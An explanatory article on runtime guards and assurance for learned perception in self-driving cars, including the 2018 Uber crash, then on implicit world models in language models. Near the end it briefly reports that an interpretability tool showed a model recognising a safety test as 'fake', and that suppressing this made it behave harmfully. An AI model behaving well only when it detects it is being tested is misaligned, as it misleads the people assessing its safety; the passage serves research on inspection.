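Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to combine learned perception with guards. The table groups them by the source of the guard's local model and keeps their original numbers. A conventional backup uses no AI to perceive the road or choose its response.

| No. | Local model of the guard on the driving software | Emergency backup | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
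| 1 | No guard | None | No |
| 3 | The driving software's own learned model | None | No |
| 5 | A second learned model | None | No |
| 6 | A learned model that the driving software shares, built by several different perception systems | None | Weakly |
| 2 | No such guard | Conventional | Yes |
| 4 | The driving software's own learned model | Conventional | Yes |
| 7 | A learned model that the driving software shares, built by several different perception systems | Conventional | Yes |
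| 8 | A learned model that the driving software shares, built by several different perception systems | Several conventional guards, each for different conditions | Yes |

Every design that Bloomfield and Rushby consider fully assurable has a conventional backup. The strong safety claim rests on a small model, perhaps a few radar readings and a braking formula, rather than on the detailed map the car uses to drive. This supports their view that assurance needs an explicit model, but the central model is the backup's. The safety claim also covers only hazards that the backup can detect and prevent.

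Design 2, the simplest of these, suits a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s, reacts within one second and slows down at 3 m/s². It travels up to 15 m before reacting and 37.5 m while braking, so it needs 52.5 m to stop. If its position could be wrong by 5 m, the guard must intervene 57.5 m from the boundary. A conventional navigation system supplies the position, so the guard needs no image recognition. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes similar monitoring of limits on a drone's altitude and speed.

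An assured guard can support a very strong claim. Suppose that, without a geofence, the flight software would take the aircraft out of its permitted area once in 1,000 hours, and engineers are 99.9% confident that the geofence has no relevant fault. The expected rate of escapes with the geofence is then at most about one in a million hours, as long as the geofence is no more likely to be faulty when the flight software is bad. But the geofence does not prevent a collision with a crane inside the area.

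Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers can sometimes change a system's purpose so that such a guard becomes possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus could run on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

The nearest equivalent on ordinary roads is automatic emergency braking. In its basic form, a radar measures the distance to an object ahead, and a simple control law determines when to brake. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2024 that a US rule would make it standard on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. They think engineers could strongly assure it for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

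The American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Like other simple guards, these systems also raise false alarms and intervene harshly. The driving software then has to plan around them, and may reject a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the brake. One argument for simple guards is that, although accidents can begin in many ways, a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve. A guard might therefore need only a few responses, if engineers can show that it always chooses the right one.

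### Benefits and costs in tests

*CoSafe* (2026) tests a guard in simulation with several driving systems on the InterDrive benchmark, and reports 87.8% fewer safety violations than without the guard. The cars also completed 16% more of their routes on average. That would be unlikely if the guard had simply stopped them whenever safety was uncertain, though the average does not show how many interventions were unnecessary.

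*CoSafe* also reports results for an earlier guard, ARGUS, which reduced total violations from 34 to 23 when used with a driving system called TCP. However, two of the four types of violation increased, one from four cases to six and the other from four to five. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they are still a reason to count each type separately, because a guard that brakes to avoid one collision may make another more likely.

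A guard with its own conventional sensing can be costly even when the driving software makes no mistakes. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, add such a guard to protect a car whose learned perception misses obstacles. It uses lidar and a geometric method that is certain to detect an object at distance x if its height h satisfies

h ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the sensor and the method. If k were 0.01 and c were 0.2 m, for example, the guard would be sure to detect an object 0.5 m high from 30 m away. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car could stop in that distance from about 18 m/s. For an object 0.4 m high, both the guaranteed distance and the safe speed would fall, to 20 m and about 14 m/s.

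This guarantee does not depend on the neural network, but it covers only objects that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. The guard's only response is a full stop. It also treats everything in its field of view as being in the car's path, so it may brake for an object in the next lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that this caution can substantially reduce performance.

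Bansal and colleagues address this by letting the guard use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The guard brakes for an object in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores objects further to the side. It can also report to the driving software which limit a plan would break, and allow the software to propose another plan before overriding it. In simulation, they found that this cooperative design improved performance.

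Safety standards normally prohibit a guard from relying on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues prove that a cooperative guard, which relies on learned lane detection, preserves the original guarantee if lane detection works correctly and neither it nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. The risk rises if both fail together. Suppose a lane error causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the cooperative guard half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of a crash is 10% with the original guard, about 33% with the cooperative one and 55% with no guard. In their simulation, both estimates came from a single network that used the same camera and lidar data, so low sun might well make both wrong at once, and the proof does not establish how often that would happen.

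Because real emergencies are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh a guard's benefits. Suppose a guard prevents one crash and brakes needlessly 100 times over 100,000 km. If one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the guard causes one crash for every ten it prevents, which is probably worthwhile. If one in 50 does, it causes two crashes for every one it prevents. An evaluation that counts only prevented violations cannot distinguish these cases.

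### Defence in depth

The main reply to the objection that simple guards are crude is that the guards should rarely have to act. Bloomfield and Rushby take their model from nuclear power stations, which usually have three layers of control. An operational system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant begins to leave a safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. A shutdown system stops the reactor when conditions become unsafe. Engineers strongly assure only the shutdown system, but the limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

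A car could have the same three layers. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the driving software classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. At close range, the emergency system detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer, which also uses machine learning, could have detected an unidentified object earlier and made the car change lanes as a precaution. An RSS guard could be part of this layer.

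*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) provides some experimental support for this reply. It describes simulated encounters with pedestrians that would end in a collision unless a safety mechanism intervened. Adding a shield halved the time the emergency brake was active, while the distance to the nearest pedestrian stayed similar. The car also tended to use the brake and throttle less.

The middle layer may handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to the emergency brake, so halving the demands on the brake may not halve its failures. Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to believe they are, since some scenes are difficult for any perception system. They rely only on the weaker claim that the middle layer makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate, which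 engineers can test by counting how often the emergency brake operates.

They would also make the emergency layer less crude by giving the car several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. Unlike an ordinary ODD, which covers the whole system, a micro-ODD applies to only one guard. The guard for dense traffic might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway at 35 m/s, a car with a half-second delay that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 94 m to stop. A motorway guard could therefore use cameras and image processing without AI to detect hazards further ahead and reduce the speed earlier.

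If all the guards were active at once, they could produce too many false alarms, so a selector has to choose between them. The selector must also be assured, because if it misclassified a motorway as city traffic, the car would rely on the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think that recognising the conditions is fairly simple, and that conventional software or a modest learned component might do it reliably enough.

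Defence in depth helps less when the layers share a local model, because only the emergency brake can then respond to a pedestrian whom the main perception system misses. The middle layer could have its own perception, which might only need to detect an object and draw a box around it with a wide margin, without identifying it as a cyclist or working out which way they are looking. But two local models will sometimes disagree, for example about a cloud of steam above a drain, and the car may then brake unnecessarily.

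## Making the model built by perception reliable

A guard that shares the driving software's local model can be no better than that model. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows that a local model can fail even when the sensors work.

### How the Uber car lost track of a pedestrian

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software, a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 20 m/s at night when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed from the car's records how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

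| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
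| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software dropped the object's earlier positions. As a result, until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that the woman would either stand still or move along the next lane, and neither would have put her in the car's path.

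Her positions alone contained most of the necessary information. Someone who has moved 1.4 m across a road in the past second will probably move about as far in the next, however the software classifies her. There was also enough time to use it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from where it hit her. Uber limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, but even within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 m. By the time the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

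The domain model was also wrong. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so keeping the woman's earlier positions might not have been enough. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that it classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. But that version included several other changes, so the test does not show how much keeping the history helped.

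Safeguards other than a better local model could also have saved her. The NTSB found that the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Uber's system also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The crash supports the case for a simple backup guard as much as the case for better perception.

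### Predicting what the sensors should report

Jha and colleagues criticize the Uber car's model for holding little information about each object, and its software for ignoring that information when it updated the model with a new reading. They also object to the usual direction of perception, in which software works backwards from a sensor reading to the objects that caused it. This is difficult because many scenes can produce the same reading.

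They propose predictive processing, which starts from the model instead:

1. The software uses the domain model to calculate where each object in the local model should be when the next reading arrives.
2. It predicts what each sensor should report, probably as a list of objects and positions rather than individual pixels.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual report. The difference is the prediction error.
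4. If the error is small, it adjusts the local model slightly. A large error counts as a surprise, which a slower reasoning process has to resolve.

Predictions can also make sensing more efficient. A program that looks for lane markings can start near their expected position, and may find a scuffed line that it would have missed if it had searched the whole image.

Jha and colleagues compare the method to a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking quantities such as position and speed. The filter combines a prediction x with a reading z according to their variances, P and R. A variance is the average squared error that engineers expect, so a less accurate source has a larger one. The new estimate is

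x + P/(P + R) × (z − x)

Suppose the model predicts a gap of 40.0 m to the car ahead and the camera network outputs 40.6 m, each with a variance of 1 m². The filter weights the two equally, so the estimate becomes 40.3 m. Its variance falls to 0.5 m² because the two sources together are more accurate than either alone. The filter then raises the variance before the next reading, since the car ahead may have changed speed.

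To decide whether an error is a surprise, the software divides its square by the combined variance:

(z − x)² / (P + R)

For the reading of 40.6 m, this gives 0.36/2 = 0.18. If the camera network reports 28 m instead, the result is 144/2 = 72. A threshold of 9 allows errors of up to three standard deviations, so the second reading is a surprise. A filter without this check would average the prediction and the reading and set the gap at 34 m, which neither supports.

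The software can also keep rival models of the same object and favour the one whose predictions have smaller errors. In Tempe, one model might have treated the woman as a cyclist riding along the lane at 5 m/s, and another as a pedestrian crossing it at 1.4 m/s. Over half a second, the first would predict that she moved 2.5 m along the road, and the second that she moved 0.7 m across it. The software could have kept all her earlier positions while it compared the models, and after a few readings the pedestrian model would have had the smaller errors. But this works only if the domain model allows pedestrians to cross there.

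### What happens after a surprise

Predictive processing is the fast half of what Jha and colleagues call a dual-process architecture. The slow half uses general knowledge and reasoning to work out why a prediction was wrong. This division resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow human thinking, though they justify it on engineering grounds.

The slow process can respond to a surprise by changing how the car uses its sensors, changing the model, or changing the car's situation. If the camera network reports 28 m while the radar still measures 40 m, the network has probably made a mistake, and the car can ignore the network for a few frames. If the radar also measures 28 m, another car has probably moved into the gap and should be added to the model. If low sun is dazzling the cameras, the car could move into the shade of a lorry. Until the cause is clear, a guard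 against hitting the car ahead should use the smaller gap.

The slow process can also prevent surprises. When a lorry blocks the view, the slow process can add a "ghost" to the model, a vehicle that no sensor has detected but that might be behind the lorry. The car then avoids manoeuvres that would be dangerous if the vehicle were there. If another vehicle that the sensors have been tracking suddenly disappears, the slow process might infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white lorry against a bright sky.

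In another of their examples, the camera network detects a bicycle on a motorway, but the bicycle is a picture painted on the back of a van. The slow process uses the rule that bicycles are not allowed on motorways to conclude that the object must be a van. Jha and colleagues claim that such reasoning can only make the model more conservative, and therefore safer. This is plausible for ghosts, which rule out some actions, but not for the bicycle. If a cyclist really had strayed onto the motorway, the rule would remove them from the model. Uber's software had a similar flaw because it did not allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks. It would be safer to keep the bicycle in the model as an unlikely alternative and have the guard check actions against both possibilities.

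Surprise may also be too narrow a trigger for the slow process. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), which develops a similar design for image classification, argues that ambiguity and novelty should trigger it too. An unfamiliar object that stays where the model predicts causes no surprise about its position, even if the car cannot identify it. The paper also emphasises the time available for a decision, which matters because slow reasoning is of little use if it starts 1.2 seconds before an impact.

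### What researchers have built

The 2020 paper contains no mathematics or case study. In slides from July 2022, Jha and colleagues still say that the approach needs experimental validation, though they add that Jha's group has some. That group's work includes a run-time monitor, which Roy, Cobb and colleagues describe in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*. The monitor has two layers, based on predictive processing and the dual-process theory, and they tried it on image classification and object detection.

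SRI's Trinity tool models the context of observations, including what surrounds an object and what came before it, and measures surprise as the mismatch between the observations and the model's predictions. Its developers have used it to detect unfamiliar inputs, new classes of object and adversarial attacks, and to make a controller account for uncertainty. A related project, TrinityAI, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, much like the dual-process design. SRI intends it to cope with inputs outside its training.

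Much of this work concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. A network's confidence is a poor guide because networks can be wrong with high confidence, as Jha points out in *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*. One alternative is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct images. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests the image is unfamiliar. Jha and colleagues recommend such methods as a precaution but do not think they contribute much to assurance, since changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

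Other methods offer a statistical guarantee. Jha's slides mention iDECODe (2022), which uses conformal detection. In the simplest form of conformal detection, engineers score 999 familiar images by how strange each one looks. The car raises an alarm if a new image ranks among the ten strangest of the thousand. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. At ten images a second, that still allows an average of up to one false alarm every ten seconds. The guarantee also does not limit how many unfamiliar images the method misses. For example, it might miss a low, flat trailer on an ordinary road because the trailer occupies so little of the image that the whole scene looks familiar.

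Engineers can also estimate a network's overall accuracy in new conditions, instead of judging each image separately. A method described on SRI's *Deep Learning* page predicts a classifier's accuracy after conditions have changed, without labels for the new images. The tests used traffic signs and a driving dataset with camera and lidar data. An operator could use such an estimate to detect that a fleet's perception had deteriorated in a new city, but not to identify a particular pedestrian whom a car was about to miss.

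A monitor for the operational design domain checks conditions that engineers have specified, such as the type of road, whereas an out-of-distribution detector compares inputs with the training data. Uber's system had a simple domain monitor. The NTSB reports that the software could start only on a premapped route and warned the operator before the car left it, while the operator was responsible for conditions such as bad weather. The monitor could not have prevented the crash, because it happened in permitted weather and lighting, on a permitted route that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

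More recent work mostly refines run-time checking. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks with excellent test results often perform below specification in use because the inputs have changed, and outlines a framework that uses estimates of a network's uncertainty to address this. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) argues that a measure of surprise should capture changes in the system and its surroundings as well as deviations from a fixed model. When it starts to rain, for instance, every stop may take a car longer than its domain model predicts. The model then needs a lower braking rate, because correcting the car's position after each stop would not remove the cause of the error.

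The argument for the full design depends on two claims that this work does not test. The first is that small prediction errors reliably mean the local model is a safe approximation, and the second is that the car's response to a surprise keeps it a safe approximation. Good detector performance on a collection of unfamiliar images does not establish either claim. To test the first, researchers would have to measure how often a car's model is dangerously wrong while its prediction errors are small. To test the second, they would have to surprise a complete car many times and record whether its model recovered soon enough. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only "modest confidence" for the dual-process design and still rely on the emergency backup for dependability.

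### Situations that are hard for every system

Adding a second perception system seems a more direct way to make the local model reliable. But if each system misses a pedestrian once in 10⁴ encounters, both will miss the pedestrian once in 10⁸ encounters only if their failures are independent. The same condition applies to layers of guards.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller explained in 1989 why engineers cannot take independence for granted, extending earlier work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Let a(x) be the probability that system A fails in situation x, and b(x) the probability that system B does. Even if the two fail independently within each situation, the overall probability that both fail is

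E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a(x)] E[b(x)] + Cov(a, b)

where E is the average over all situations and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two systems tend to find the same situations difficult. Multiplying the failure rates gives only the first term on the right.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because a pedestrian in dark clothes is standing in front of a low sun. Each system fails in 10% of the hard encounters and never in the others, so its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴. The probability that both fail is

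0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

This is 1,000 times the figure from simple multiplication, and the second system has reduced the risk only tenfold.

In Littlewood and Miller's model, diverse systems can also fail together less often than independent ones. If low sun is hard only for the camera system, and a metal bridge is hard only for the radar system, the covariance is negative. In the extreme case where neither ever fails in the other's hard situations, they never fail together. Engineers should therefore look for systems with different weaknesses, which two networks that use the same camera are unlikely to have. Jha and colleagues doubt that different interpretations of the same sensor data fail independently, but they think independence is plausible for different kinds of sensor.

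Some situations may be hard for all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included an event like the one in San Francisco, where a pedestrian was thrown into the path of a Cruise car. They also warn that difficult cases do not seem to become much rarer as developers deal with more of them. Testing cannot settle the matter either, because it would take about 300 million encounters without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures is below 10⁻⁸. A test of about 300,000 failure-free encounters is more feasible, but it would only show that the rate is below 10⁻⁵.

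Diverse systems also have to be combined well. The Uber car had lidar, radar and cameras, but its software switched priority between sensors, which contributed to the changing classifications. Predictive processing is more orderly because every sensor corrects the same model, and more accurate sensors have more influence. But if two sensors make the same mistake, their readings agree and may produce no prediction error to reveal it.

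### When the model confirms its own errors

The most serious objection to predictive processing is that a wrong model can produce wrong predictions that the sensors then appear to confirm. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot see red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none and its sensors detect none, and the prediction error stays at zero until the car hits a red car.

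Guiding perception by what the system expects to see can make this worse. At roadworks, new lane markings may run alongside the faint remains of the old ones. A program that searches near the expected position might find the old line and report a small error, even though a search of the whole image would have found the new one.

An error that grows gradually can also go undetected. In the Kalman filter example, suppose the true gap stays at 40 m, but spray from the road makes the camera network overestimate it by one more metre with each reading, and the variance of the filter's prediction returns to 1 m² before each reading. Each new estimate moves halfway towards the reading, so the prediction error never exceeds 2 m and the surprise score never exceeds 2. After 12 readings, which take just over a second at ten per second, the model's estimate of the gap is about 51 m. A sudden error of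 the same size would have scored about 60.

Jha and colleagues reply that developers must rule out systematic faults before the car goes on the road. They propose building a simulated world, presenting it to the car's perception software, and comparing the model the software builds with that simulated world. They suggest that a few million simulated miles could be enough, because the aim is to find general faults, such as blindness to red cars, rather than every rare event. Engineers could also introduce errors deliberately to check that surprises occur when they should.

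This should work for red cars, which are common and easy to simulate. The low, flat trailers are harder because the camera network misjudges only one leading vehicle in 100,000. A test with a million vehicles in realistic proportions would produce about ten such errors, but only if the network misjudges simulated trailers as often as real ones. Independent sensing on the road is still necessary. A radar that measured 40 m throughout would expose the camera network's growing error, provided the spray did not also affect the radar. Engineers could also have the software search every few frames without the model's predictions, which would help with the roadworks but not with red cars.

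### Choosing the surprise threshold

The threshold determines how large an error can pass without triggering the slow process. If the errors in the Kalman filter example follow a bell curve and are independent, ten readings a second would give these results:

| Threshold | Largest error that passes | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.2 m | 37 seconds |
| 16 | 5.7 m | 26 minutes |
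| 25 | 7.1 m | 48 hours |

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when the surprise stays above a threshold of 9 for three readings in a row. If errors in successive readings were independent, false alarms would occur only about once in two months of driving. Real errors tend to come in runs, so false alarms would be much more frequent. Waiting for three readings also adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

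Another reply is that a surprise need not lead to hard braking. *CENTRY* (2026), which concerns the monitoring of risks from AI systems, says that surprise measures a mismatch with a model and "is not a risk label". A car ahead that slows gently for no visible reason is surprising but hardly dangerous, while a child standing by the road may be expected and still call for caution. The software could therefore use a low threshold to start the slow process, ease off the accelerator while it runs, and brake hard only if the guard's safety condition requires it.

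Uber's engineers dealt with false alarms differently. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. In Tempe, the delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained before impact. If the software then found that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber later removed the delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

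## Language models, their implicit world models and external checks

The Uber car's local model was poor, but it listed objects and their positions, and investigators could read it afterwards. A large language model has no such list. It is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and people now use such networks to write software, answer customers and operate other programs. When one produces a dangerous answer, an assessor has no explicit model of the world to compare with the facts.

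### The claim that language models are model-free

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby called language models "model-free" because, they argued, these systems model language but have no explicit representation of the world. People in conversation rely on a shared context and on some idea of what the other person is thinking. A driving instructor, for example, needs a model of the pupil's model of the Highway Code. On this account, a language model's sentences fit such a context only through statistical association, so users should expect frequent failures. One example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which can add phrases that nobody spoke. In a medical record, this could result in a wrong list of prescribed drugs.

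Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that language models perform far better than their training goal would suggest, and that implicit world models may have emerged from the training data. Such models would partly explain the good performance, and their unpredictability would explain the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that the flaws are irregular, inevitable and impossible to fix unless developers build assurable world models into the language models or into guards around them. Yet in the paper's conclusion they write that language models have "no world model at all" and are "therefore completely unpredictable", which does not fit their concession.

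Irregular failures are a problem even when they are rare. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from Philip Koopman of two systems that each fail about once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, engineers would have seen every fault in the first system about ten times and could have repaired them all. In the second, they would have seen about 1,000 failures, nearly all from different faults, and repairing those faults would still leave 99% of the total. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system, but offer no measurements to support this.

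They also think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people on many tasks, needs an accurate predictive model of its world, and that current technology will therefore not lead to it.

### A network that learned a board

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) defines a language model as having a world model if it meets two conditions. Researchers must be able to recover some relevant property of the world from the network's internal activity, and that activity must contribute causally to the network's predictions.

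The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and each move must trap and flip some of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, about a quarter of all games, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

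They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe might still detect information that the network does not use, so Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed. If the network used this representation, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. Unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. After the change, the average was 0.12. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

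The probes that worked in 2022 were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they did worse because the network being probed represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked once researchers looked for those categories. An inspector who looks for the wrong variables can therefore miss a model that is there. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the hypothesis with another method, which identified board positions with up to 99% accuracy.

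These results show that a network trained only to predict tokens can contain a world model. But Othello is a small world with fixed rules, and 20 million random games cover it unusually well.

### Taxi routes with an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a larger world, the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from a starting point to a destination, some using only shortest paths and others using random walks through the streets. The results looked excellent at first, as 97% of the shortest-path network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

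The researchers then tested whether the network had a coherent map by checking two properties that any such map must have. If two routes with the same destination lead to the same intersection, the same onward directions must be legal after both. If two routes lead to different intersections, some onward directions must be legal after one and not the other.

| Test | Shortest-path network | Random-walk network |
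|---|---|---|
| Predicts a legal next turn | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| A probe can read the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Recognises directions that tell two places apart | 20% | 100% |

The first two rows report the usual tests, and both networks pass them. The other rows show that the shortest-path network has nothing like a street map. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above other streets.

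A simplified game shows why the usual tests can miss such faults. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and they may legally choose any column that is not full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it represents nothing about the board.

The faulty map made the shortest-path network bad at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues forced it to take its lowest-ranked legal turn 1% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still completed about half its routes when forced to take such a turn 75% of the time. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Training a system only on examples of good behaviour can therefore give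 it a much worse world model than training it on varied data.

The taxi models are small by today's standards, and their design also limited their performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that using 48 layers instead of 12 improved performance substantially. The Manhattan routes are still in use as a benchmark, including in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models of the time on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating arrangement, but when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. That result is now dated, but the test would be just as useful for a current model.

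### Planets without Newton's law

A world model should also help with new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law,

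F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should have needed little extra data. Instead its predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance does not even appear. As a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then found Newton's law for all five samples, so the task was possible.

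In a smaller test, they gave three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the force at the other moments, and most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. A model with text about Newton's law in its training data can therefore fail to apply the law to unlabelled numbers. The test did not measure how well the same model would solve a physics problem stated in words.

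The Othello experiments in the same paper suggest that the networks had instead kept roughly as much of the board as their original task required. When researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. Training on game moves still helped with a different task, judging which player had more discs. A transformer with that training later learned to do this with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without it.

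### What researchers found inside language models in 2026

Ordinary language models have to keep track of changing situations too. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using short texts about seven boxes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2", followed by a question about one box. A probe for the location of every object mentioned, regardless of which box the question was about, was right less than 30% of the time (guessing would give about 12%). A probe for whether an object was in the box in question was right almost 90% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

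So the models gathered the relevant facts about one box when the question arrived, instead of maintaining a list of what was in each box. They also handled removal in a fragile way, by marking the object's name so that it became less likely to appear in any answer. Tang and colleagues predicted failures from this mechanism and confirmed them. For instance, if a text put a jar in each of two boxes, removing one jar might make the other disappear from the answer as well.

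A guard on a warehouse robot that used such a model might try to read the contents of all the boxes from the model's internal state before each movement. It would find very little, even if the model could answer a question about any one box. However, Tang and colleagues mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, which is much older and smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and those may work differently.

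Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces research on a more recent system, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presents the Jacobian lens. This tool calculates how a small change in the network's internal activity affects the probability of each token, now or later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. For any moment in the model's processing, it then produces a short list of words that the current activity tends to make more likely, including words that never appear in the output.

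The lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had registered that search results might contain hidden instructions. During a safety test, it also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed this internal activity, the model behaved harmfully in some tests, so an assessor who had looked only at its answers would have been too optimistic about its safety.

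As an inspection tool, though, the lens falls far short of a local model. Its developers describe it as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it does not capture most of the network's internal features. A list of words also leaves out quantities and relations. An assessor might infer from the word "trailer" that the network had registered a trailer, but not that it had placed the trailer at 30 m instead of 15 m. If "pedestrian" is missing from the list, the network may still have detected a pedestrian in a form that the lens cannot read.

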